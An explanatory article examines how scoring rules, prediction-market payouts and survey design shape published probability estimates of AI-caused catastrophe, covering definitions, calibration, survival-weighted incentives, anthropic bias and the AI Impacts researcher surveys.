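# How elicitation incentives shape probability estimates of AI catastrophe

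## What the estimates measure and what a reward can change

Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, differ by a factor of more than 100. Experts on a standing panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

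Probability estimates of AI catastrophe come from a process that forecasting researchers call elicitation. Someone words a question, sets a format for the answer, and decides whether to offer a reward. Surveys usually offer no reward for accuracy. Forecasting platforms award points and rankings, prediction markets pay money on contracts that depend on an event, and tournaments give prizes. The theory behind these rewards developed around questions like tomorrow's weather, where the answer arrives soon and the forecaster can still collect the reward. If the question is about human extinction, the forecaster may not be alive to collect it.

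It isn't safe to assume that the low and high estimates concern the same event, or that the rewards were strong enough to change people's answers. Both would have to be true before we could attribute the low estimates to rewards for accuracy and dismiss the high ones as talk.

### What "AI catastrophe" can mean

People who discuss AI risk often quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Even reports of one person's estimate can differ on which outcome it covers. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, while the Forecasting Research Institute attributes a much stronger claim to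 him, a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

Extinction is the narrowest of the events, but even extinction needs a threshold, because a few people might survive for years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

A wider event is mass death that may fall short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the panel's event as AI directly causing, within five years, the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. From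 here on, "AI catastrophe" means this event unless a source defines the term differently.

Forecasters can interpret the clause about cause in different ways. In their written reasons, some LEAP forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI routes as large risks in their own right. So two people who agree completely about the future can give different numbers if one attributes an AI-assisted pandemic to AI and the other attributes it to whoever released the virus.

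Permanent disempowerment is a different kind of event because it doesn't require anyone to die. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which AI systems hold all the power while billions of people live comfortably could count under that wording but wouldn't meet either death threshold. A catastrophe that killed a billion people but left the survivors in control would meet LEAP's threshold without being permanent disempowerment. Readers can't convert one estimate into the other without knowing what the forecaster thinks about both events.

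Some authors also call smaller harms catastrophic. LEAP asked the same panel about both a smaller harm and the 10% death threshold in one survey in May and June 2026, so the answers are directly comparable. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. For the 10% death threshold by the same year, the median expert gave 2%, so the change in definition alone made about a thirtyfold difference.

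The same thing happens less visibly between studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, with 272 AI experts. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, the experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business goes on as usual. These estimates are far above LEAP's 0.3% for the same year, but the two studies define catastrophe differently. On the Delphi study's scale, which MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* reproduces, "catastrophic" begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and also includes outcomes such as the breakdown of public trust. LEAP requires more than 800 times as many deaths.

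Some changes of wording matter less. The 2023 researcher survey put its extinction question in four variants, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. All four described something close to extinction, so the comparison mainly tests phrasing and offers little evidence about how estimates change with the size of the disaster.

### Calibration

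Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A single forecast of 10% is compatible with either outcome, and that outcome alone can't show whether the forecaster should have said 5% or 20%.

Smaller probabilities take more forecasts to check. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and the true rate is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens. With about 300 events, that chance falls to 5%, so if none happens, an observer can reasonably begin to suspect that the true rate is lower. The same test of a 0.1% forecast takes about 3,000 events.

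Extinction by 2100 is one question, so an estimate of it has no calibration of its own. An observer can check the forecaster's calibration only on other questions that have resolved, meaning that the answers are known and the forecasts can be scored. Applying that record to extinction requires an argument that the forecaster's skill carries over. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts, which was to tie a forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast concerns the death of all humans, but sees some promise in forecasts of smaller losses of life or money, because people can observe those losses and might learn from them about the larger risks.

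Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. A reward for forecasting therefore has to encourage informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the eventual outcome into a score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) discusses a natural but flawed rule in which forecasters' scores equal the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who said 10% gets 0.1 if the event occurs and 0.9 if it does not. Someone who believes 10% can expect 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 by saying so, but 0.9 by reporting 0%. Anyone whose belief is below 50% does best under this rule by reporting 0%,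 so a survey of AI risk that used it would find almost no risk.

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport by giving the honest report the best expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) sets out a stricter form, in which no other report can match the honest one's expected score. Economists call a reward with this property incentive-compatible.

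The two proper scoring rules used most in practice are the Brier score and the logarithmic (log) score. Here, p is the probability the forecaster believes, q is the probability they report, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better, while a higher log score is better.

Brier penalty: (q − o)²

Log score: ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

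(Neyman adds up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier figure below and has no effect on the argument.) That honesty is the best policy under the Brier score takes two lines to show:

Expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (q − p)², is the average extra penalty for reporting q instead of p, and it is zero only when q = p. For the log score, the corresponding penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q = p.

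### How weak the reward is at small probabilities

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest reporting earns the best expected score, but the advantage over misreporting may be too small for anyone to notice, which is a problem when the forecasts are about catastrophic risks.

| Belief | Report | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 41% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
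| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 49.1% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |

Under the Brier score, reporting a 1% risk of catastrophe as 0.1% adds the same expected penalty as reporting a 50% chance as 49.1%. If an organiser deducts $1,000 times the penalty from a forecaster's fee, reporting 10% as 1% costs the forecaster $8.10 in expectation, and reporting 1% as 0.1% costs 8 cents. To raise that 8 cents to $10, the organiser would have to put about $123,000 at risk on that one question.

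Even those 8 cents are an average that few forecasters will ever experience. In the 99 cases out of 100 when the event does not happen, someone who said 0.1% scores slightly better than someone who honestly said 1%, and the honest forecaster recovers the lost points only in the hundredth case.

The log score is better at separating small probabilities. An organiser can multiply any proper rule by a constant, so Brier and log units are not comparable, but the patterns down each column are. Misreporting 1% as 0.1% lowers the expected log score nearly 90 times as much as misreporting 50% as 49.1%, whereas the two errors lower the expected Brier score equally. Neyman explains such differences geometrically, by plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against the forecaster's belief. Every proper rule gives a convex curve, and the expected loss from a misreport is the gap, at the true belief,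 between the curve and its tangent at the reported value. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the log curve bends in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 50% and about 101 at 1%, so the gap widens much faster near zero. Neyman therefore recommends the log score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

Under the log score, a forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. No one can collect an unlimited penalty, so an organiser who pays by log score has to set a lowest permitted report, and the rule can't distinguish between beliefs below that floor. The log score also still gives forecasters less incentive to be accurate at low probabilities. A tenfold understatement lowers the expected score by only about a tenth as much when the forecaster believes the probability is 1% as when they believe it is 10%.

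### Risk aversion, and beliefs without a number

The algebra above assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. Most people also dislike risk, because an extra dollar is worth more to them when they have less. Under a Brier penalty, a person who reports a small probability loses little if the event doesn't occur and a lot if it does. Raising the report narrows that gap, much as insurance would. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) derives the condition for the best report, which generally differs from the person's true belief when utility is not linear in money.

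How much risk aversion distorts a report depends on the stakes. Suppose a forecaster has logarithmic utility for money, believes an event has a 1% chance of happening, and will receive $1 minus the Brier penalty. If that payment is all the money the forecaster has, the best report is about 7%. With another $100 in the bank, it is 1.01%. Risk aversion therefore has little effect when prizes are small. But small prizes also give forecasters almost no reason to be careful about small probabilities, and a stake of $123,000 is outside the range in which most people are indifferent to risk.

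A known way around this is to keep the prize fixed and let the report change only the chance of winning it. Kiefer credits the economist Edi Karni with a method of this kind for probabilities and extends it to other quantities. Such methods do not help when money is worth more in one outcome than in the other, which Kiefer calls, in passing, "a very difficult problem". A prize payable after extinction is the most extreme case of this problem.

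Proper rules also assume that the forecaster has a single probability to report. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner reports that he has also said anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Singh and colleagues study forecasters like this, whose belief is a range. If someone's belief is no sharper than "between 1% and 20%", a Brier penalty gives them a reason to stay inside the range but no reason to prefer any point in it, because each point is the best report for some belief they have not ruled out. Singh and colleagues find a strictly proper rule for ranges only when the person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster something about how they will turn a range into a decision. Forecasting platforms and surveys usually ask for one number without providing this information, so something other than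 the reward determines which number within their range such forecasters report.

### Four ways a reward can move a published number

A reward could still change an estimate of AI catastrophe by making people more honest, making them think harder, changing who takes part, or changing whose view counts most when an organiser combines many answers into one.

Forecasters need to be paid for honesty only if they have some reason to report something other than what they believe. Harford lists several motives for making predictions that are unrelated to accuracy: making small talk, grabbing attention, and building a reputation. An expected loss of 8 cents will not outweigh any of these.

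Kiefer points out that multiplying a reward leaves the best report unchanged, while the work an expert puts in will depend on how much the reward is worth. In Neyman's geometry, the expected score lost through a misreport equals the expected score gained from the information that would correct it. A forecaster who starts at 0.1%, and whom a week's reading would move to 1%, can therefore expect to gain 0.000081 Brier points. People sometimes work hard regardless. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words of reasons across the first three. These figures are good evidence of effort, but they don't show how much of it came from the reward and how much from interest in the subject.

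A reward also affects who takes part. People who enjoy being scored will join a forecasting tournament, while researchers without time for dozens of questions may only fill in a ten-minute survey. If the two groups differ in their views about AI, the tournament and the survey will produce different estimates even though the reward hasn't changed anyone's mind.

Finally, most published figures are aggregates. The 1,321 answers in the 2023 researcher survey have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so reporting the mean instead of the median more than triples the result. Some reward schemes also give some participants more weight than others. In a prediction market, a trader who stakes more money moves the price further, and a forecasting platform may give more weight to users with better records. If a sceptic believes 0.1% and a worried colleague believes 20%, their average with equal weights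 is about 10%. It falls to about 2% if the sceptic has earned nine times the weight.

A reward can change the estimate an individual gives by affecting their honesty or effort. It can also change who participates and how their estimates are weighted, which can shift the published number substantially even if every individual gives the same estimate they would have given without a reward. A market price below a survey median therefore does not necessarily mean that having money at stake made anyone more sceptical.

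To isolate the effect of a reward cleanly, researchers would randomly assign similar people to different rewards and ask them the same question at the same time. Comparisons between published estimates fall far short of this because the estimates also differ in time horizon, conditions and even whether the respondents are human. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. For 2050, they gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The insiders' estimates listed in *Will AI kill us all* (2026) include one of over 10% for the next decade, one of about 50% with no date, and one of 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. In September 2026, an ensemble of AI models gave 6% for a catastrophe by 2050, while LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

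Such differences can be large even without rewards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Its question was adapted from the 2023 researcher survey and nearly identical to it. Before the event, the audience's median was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%, and neither group was rewarded for accuracy. The paper attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend and other differences between the two populations. It also cites an added word in the question, answers in bins instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

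## Why rewards fail when a question resolves only after a catastrophe

Those differences arose without any rewards. When the question is about a catastrophe, a reward can add its own distortion, because the forecaster may be unable to use it in the one case where a high forecast would have earned it. As the economist Robin Hanson writes in *Refuge Markets*, if the world ends, "no one is left afterward to collect on bets". The size of the effect on real forecasts is less clear, because some catastrophes leave most people alive and some forecasters may never think about the reward.

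### The argument and its premises

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, a strictly proper scoring rule sets the forecaster's reward, which arrives only after the question resolves. Second, the catastrophe would change what the reward is worth to the forecaster, who cares only about its expected value. Third, the forecaster works all this out and reports whichever number maximizes that expected value.

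As before, p is the forecaster's belief and q the report. The survival weight, λ, is what a reward is worth to the forecaster after the catastrophe, as a fraction of its worth if the catastrophe does not happen. If the rule gives a score of S₁(q) when the event happens and S₀(q) when it does not, the report is worth, on average:

λp S₁(q) + (1 − p) S₀(q)

Dividing this by λp + 1 − p, which does not depend on q, leaves the best report unchanged and gives:

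r S₁(q) + (1 − r) S₀(q), where r = λp / (1 − p + λp)

This is the expected score of someone who believes r and whose reward keeps its full value. Under a strictly proper rule, that person does best by reporting r. So the forecaster who believes p also does best by reporting r:

q = λp / (1 − p + λp)

q / (1 − q) = λ × p / (1 − p)

The reported odds are the odds the forecaster believes, multiplied by λ. A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With λ = 0.1, the best report has odds of 1 to 90, or about 1.1%. The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the scoring rule, so the Brier score and the log score produce the same distortion.

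| Belief | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 0% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% | 91% |

With λ = 0, everyone who is not certain of doom does best by reporting zero. The log score's unlimited penalty for a mistaken 0% doesn't change this, because the forecaster would incur it only when penalties no longer matter. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a real example in a 2017 Econlib post about his bet with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI would end the world. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause. Widening the bet would have changed who owed whom only if the world had ended for some other reason, in which case Caplan could not have collected.

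### Why a reader cannot correct for the distortion

Someone who sees only the report cannot infer the person's belief without knowing λ. A report of 1% is the best choice for a person who believes 1% and has λ = 1, but it is also roughly the best choice for someone who believes 9% and has λ = 0.1, or who believes 50% and has λ = 0.01.

Economists call this the identification problem, and it is not specific to catastrophes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, but money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he did, because they could enjoy it together. Under a quadratic scoring rule (the family that includes the Brier score), she maximizes her expected utility by reporting 90%.

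Tsakas also shows that no reward scheme can solve the problem by itself. Two people can hold different beliefs but rank every set of payments identically, because a difference in what money is worth to them in each outcome offsets the difference in belief. They will therefore give the same report under any scheme, and at least one of them will be misreporting their belief. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Most researchers have also accepted it. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023), almost all published methods for eliciting beliefs assume that money is worth the same in every outcome.

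Tsakas's own solution is to pay for forecasts of a different event. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he has an even chance of getting the placebo. She cares whether he recovers or stays paralyzed, but beyond that she doesn't care which pill he took. The questioner pays her to forecast the chance that he took the placebo if he recovers, and the chance that he took it if he doesn't. Each forecast pays out within a single outcome, so the value of money to her in that outcome scales all her possible rewards equally and can't bias her. If she believes he has a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo and 30% on the drug, her honest answers are 25% and about 56%. The questioner can calculate the 10% from these answers and the even chance of a placebo.

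In principle this would work even for a catastrophe that destroyed 99% of money's value, because forecasters would still do best by answering honestly for the remaining 1%. It cannot work for extinction, because one of the two forecasts would be about a world in which everyone had died, and nobody would be left to receive a reward for it.

### When survivors value the reward more

A catastrophe that leaves the forecaster alive but poor raises λ above 1. Under the logarithmic utility from the earlier risk-aversion example, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone who has lost nine-tenths of their wealth. If the payment still arrives and can buy things, λ is 10, and a forecaster who believes the probability of catastrophe is 10% does best by reporting about 53%.

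Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, discuss a "no-stakes condition", under which the forecaster has nothing to gain or lose from the event apart from the payment for the forecast. They find that outside stakes can distort reports whenever utility is not linear in money, whether the questioner uses scoring rules, lotteries or promissory notes. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under every proper scoring rule, a risk-averse forecaster's best report falls if they will receive a bonus when the event happens and rises if the event will cost them money.

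Armantier and Treich then tested the prediction about bonuses in an experiment with 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Participants gave probabilities for 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, under a quadratic rule that paid up to about $9. Some also stood to gain about $4 or $18 if the event occurred. As predicted, the bonuses lowered the reported probabilities, but by less than the theory implied, and they had no obvious effect on the events with the smallest probabilities. The least likely event had a 3% chance, which is higher than many estimates of AI catastrophe. Nobody in the experiment stood to lose money from an event, so only the theory supports the claim that impoverished survivors would have reason to report high probabilities.

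Standing can gain value as well. After a disaster that half the world survived, governments might turn to the few forecasters who had warned of it, whereas few people remember who was right about a disaster that never came. The weight also varies from person to person. An Australian commenting on the essay *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* would value winnings from a bet on nuclear war more than most traders, because Australia's government seems likelier than most to keep functioning. What holds this commenter back is that the contracts pay in US dollars. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own existence as an observer, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

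### Extinction and catastrophes that people survive

Under the XPT's definition of extinction, fewer than 5,000 people survive. A person picked at random has less than a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being among them, so λ is practically zero. At LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe, 90% of people are still alive. For a forecaster with an average chance of surviving, whose money keeps its value, λ is then about 0.9, and the best report for someone who believes 2% is 1.8%. If half of all people died, the best report would be about 1%.

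Those figures leave out what happens to money. Banks, currencies and the organisation that owes the reward could all fail even if most people survived, which would bring λ close to zero. Poverty among the survivors would raise it. We don't know which effect is stronger, so we can't tell whether rewards bias forecasts of a survivable catastrophe upwards or downwards. If λ strongly influences forecasts, a reward should lower estimates of extinction much more than estimates of catastrophe. Researchers could test this by asking similar groups both questions and offering a reward to only some of them.

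The speed of a catastrophe also affects whether rewards work. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, an essay on using betting markets to guide policy, points out that some disasters would take a while to cause extinction, as when a nuclear winter sets off a cascade of failures. The extra time helps a forecaster only if the bet pays out before extinction. A question about whether an AI system will seize control of a national government could resolve "yes" with years left to spend the winnings, but a question about whether everyone has died could not.

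### Forecasters who care about more than the reward

People may tell the truth for its own sake or because others will act on their answer. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question titled *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*. The question's description includes the argument that forecasters already have a very strong incentive to be accurate when their information might help prevent the loss of everything they value.

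At low probabilities, even a weak motive to be honest is enough. Suppose λ = 0 and an organiser deducts $1,000 times the Brier penalty from a forecaster's fee. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports it loses $9 in expectation compared with reporting 0%. At 1%, the expected loss is 10 cents, which most people would give up to avoid lying. Because the Brier score penalises small differences so lightly at low probabilities, it also gives forecasters little reason to round them down to zero.

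Larger rewards make this worse. Suppose that misreporting troubles the forecaster's conscience as much as losing h(q − p)² dollars would, while the reward deducts k dollars times the Brier penalty. With λ = 0, the best report is:

q = hp / (h + k(1 − p))

If h and k are equal, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% reports 5.3%. If the organiser raises the stakes until k is ten times h, the report drops to 1%. For extinction questions, offering more money for accuracy moves this forecaster's report further from what they believe.

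Concern for others can also distort forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a hypothetical tournament team that exaggerates how fast extreme climate events are accelerating to build support for a carbon tax. Similarly, a forecaster might overstate the risk from AI to encourage governments to regulate it, or understate the risk to avoid a panic.

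Other forecasters may ignore a distant reward. The formula describes only people who are trying to maximise the reward, so it does not predict that these forecasters will report zero or any other number. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, one group received a flat fee whatever they answered. Their reports were noisier than those of the group paid for accuracy, but closer to the true probabilities. This shows that people with nothing to gain from accuracy may still try to answer the question. It is little guide to how good unpaid guesses about AI would be, because the chances in a dice game can be calculated.

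### Decades of delay

A long wait reduces the value of a reward even if no catastrophe happens. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $1,000 payable in 2100 is worth about $27 today. If the wait is the same whichever way the question resolves, both possible rewards lose the same share of their value, so the best report stays the same, but the forecaster has almost no reason to work it out. A forecaster who is 40 now would be 114 in 2100, and may not expect to collect either way.

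The wait for a reward often differs between the two outcomes, though. A question about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline but "no" only once it passes. If a catastrophe came in 2050, surviving forecasters could receive their rewards 50 years earlier than if none had occurred. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier reward would be worth about 11 times as much today, enough to cancel a λ of 0.1.

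Karger and colleagues expect delay to affect how people think as well as what they report. They think forecasters who must wait 10 to 20 years for feedback feel less accountable for accuracy, and Tetlock's earlier work suggests that people make stronger, more theory-driven forecasts when feedback comes late. They project that accuracy will fall as the horizon lengthens. They favour reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters within days for predicting another skilled group's answers. In a prediction market, delay also ties up traders' capital.

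### Track records that only survivors can read

Even if every forecaster is honest and ignores the reward, the scores for extinction questions will mislead anyone who uses them. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds, each with a 10% chance of extinction this century, and in each one a sceptic forecasts 0% and a colleague forecasts the correct 10%. Extinction happens in about 100 of them. In the other 900, the sceptic scores better, with a Brier penalty of 0 against the colleague's 0.01. The colleague has the better average across all 1,000 worlds, 0.09 against 0.1, but nobody survives to record the scores in the 100 worlds where the colleague did better.

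A proper scoring rule favours honest forecasters on average across all outcomes, including those in which nobody survives to keep score. Anyone who does survive will see the question resolve "no". If survivors then give more weight to the forecasters with the best scores, they will shift their combined estimate towards whoever said zero, even though they could not have observed any other result.

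A related idea is the "anthropic shadow," which the essay on anthropic bias explains. In 2010, a group of astronomers and philosophers, including Nick Bostrom, argued that people may underestimate some existential risks because they can only study histories that left someone alive. If an asteroid strike had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Philosophers dispute whether this should change our estimates. The problem with scores exists either way, because nobody would be left to compile them after extinction.

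When a catastrophe leaves survivors, they can record a "yes", which worsens the sceptic's score. But if catastrophes are rare, that correction may take a long time to arrive. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each decade, a forecaster who always says 0% has about a 90% chance of a perfect record after a century. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* regards this as a bigger problem for markets than the difficulty of collecting winnings, because traders who greatly overestimate the risk lose money steadily, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes. The essay suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or accidents with nuclear weapons or in biotechnology. These happen often enough to correct both optimists and pessimists. Estimating the risk of extinction from them would still require a separate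 estimate of how often a near miss becomes an actual catastrophe, which the market would not test.

### Ordinary questions that depend on survival

The possibility of human extinction also affects prices on questions that don't mention it. Suppose traders believe there is a 30% chance of an international moratorium on advanced AI before a market closes, and that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving until then with a moratorium and a 75% chance without one. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium happens has a 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5% chance of paying an owner who is alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen has a 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5% chance of doing so.

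A "yes" and a "no" contract together always pay $1, so their prices should add up to $1. A trader who can't use money after extinction will find the two equally attractive when their prices are in the ratio of 28.5 to 52.5, which puts "yes" at about 35 cents and "no" at about 65. The 35 cents is the probability of a moratorium given that humanity survives:

0.285 / (0.285 + 0.525) ≈ 35%

The essay on anthropic bias shows that, in general, the break-even price is the event's probability multiplied by the chance of survival if it happens, divided by the overall chance of survival. A reader who takes the price at face value will think the moratorium more likely than the traders do. Events that make catastrophe more likely are priced too low. "No moratorium", for example, costs 65 cents although the traders think it has a 70% chance. If money would keep half its value after the catastrophe (λ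 = 0.5), a "yes" on the moratorium would cost about 32 cents. A direct bet on the catastrophe is the limiting case, because the reward is lost exactly when the event happens.

The distortion appears only if the catastrophe could happen before the market pays out. The essay gives the example of a button that launches every nuclear missile three weeks after a president presses it. A market on whether the president will press it would settle before anyone died, so traders should price it normally.

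The effect is also small over short periods. For a one-year market on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which might slow AI down by cutting off the supply of chips, the essay assumes a 3% chance of doom that year, or 0.2% if the invasion happens. A contract worth 9 cents would then rise to 9.27 cents. It can also be hard to work out whether the effect is positive or negative. Passing an AI safety law might be a sign of careful government, or it might mean that politicians had seen something frightening. Over ten or twenty years the effect could be large, but to correct for it, a reader would need to know how traders expected the event to change the risk of extinction, which is the sort of estimate the market was meant to provide.

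### Forecasts that prompt prevention

The examples above treat the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but publishing a forecast can change it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise. Policymakers who believe the forecast respond with social distancing or vaccination, which keeps cases low and makes the forecast wrong.

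Sometimes no published forecast can be right, because publishing it changes the risk. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and that they act only when the published forecast is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% then lowers the risk to 5%, while any forecast of 10% or less leaves it at 20%. Boeken and colleagues note that this situation is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

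If governments respond gradually, an accurate forecast can exist, but a proper scoring rule may not encourage forecasters to report it. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by half a percentage point for every point in the published forecast. A forecast of 13.3% is then accurate, because publishing it lowers the risk to 13.3%. But forecasters get the best expected Brier score by publishing 22.5%, which lowers the risk to 8.75%. The expected penalty includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the actual risk, and forecasters normally can't affect it. Here, an exaggerated warning shrinks that term by making the catastrophe less likely and the outcome easier to predict, and this improves the score more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

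In this case the incentive happens to encourage prevention, but it can also discourage it. If a warning would reduce the risk from 95% to 50%, a forecaster who wanted a good score would do better to withhold the warning and predict the likely disaster.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) simulates such incentives in a simple model and often finds errors of more than 5% to 10%. The paper also proves that, for yes-or-no questions, an organiser can design a scoring rule under which the best-scoring report is as close as desired to a self-consistent forecast, if the forecast has only limited influence on the outcome. With more than two possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

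A successful warning also worsens the forecaster's record. If someone forecasts a 20% chance of catastrophe and governments act to prevent it, the forecaster receives the same Brier penalty as for a false alarm, 0.04, while a colleague who said 0% receives none.

Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts. In the example with the 10% threshold, a forecaster would give a 5% risk if governments act and a 20% risk if they do not. Both answers can be correct, as long as the forecast affects the risk only through what governments decide. Scoring them is still difficult, because only one of the two conditions will occur and the forecast may influence which one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail even for these conditional forecasts. One of their solutions pays the forecaster partly according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker,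 which brings back the original problem if the worst outcome is extinction.

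## Surveys and public statements that do not reward accuracy

An organiser can avoid these distortions by not rewarding accuracy. The large surveys of AI researchers work this way, and they produced one of the best-known figures in the debate, a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. People at AI companies also state probabilities in public. Nobody scores those either, but stating them can attract attention and, critics suspect, money.

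### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the 2023 round is the latest with published results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 survey, they wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered only two of the venues and drew 738 people, a response rate of 17%.

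The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Participants received $50 for about 15 minutes of work, whatever they answered. The payment could affect who took part, which is one of the four ways a reward can change an estimate, but it gave participants no reason to prefer one number over another or to spend time checking their answers.

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the extinction question. The basic version covered extinction or similar disempowerment from any future AI advance. A second version specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and a third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording. In a separate question, all respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task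 better and more cheaply than human workers. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
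| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming human-level AI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by any route. Yet its median estimate was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. No individual was being inconsistent, because each person saw only one version of the question. The doubling also exaggerates the difference between the two groups. People tend to round to numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of a group chooses 10% or more. In the group asked about loss of control, 51% did so, compared with 47% in the other group. Chance could account for much of that gap. Still, narrowing the question to one cause should have lowered the answers, and there is no sign that it did.

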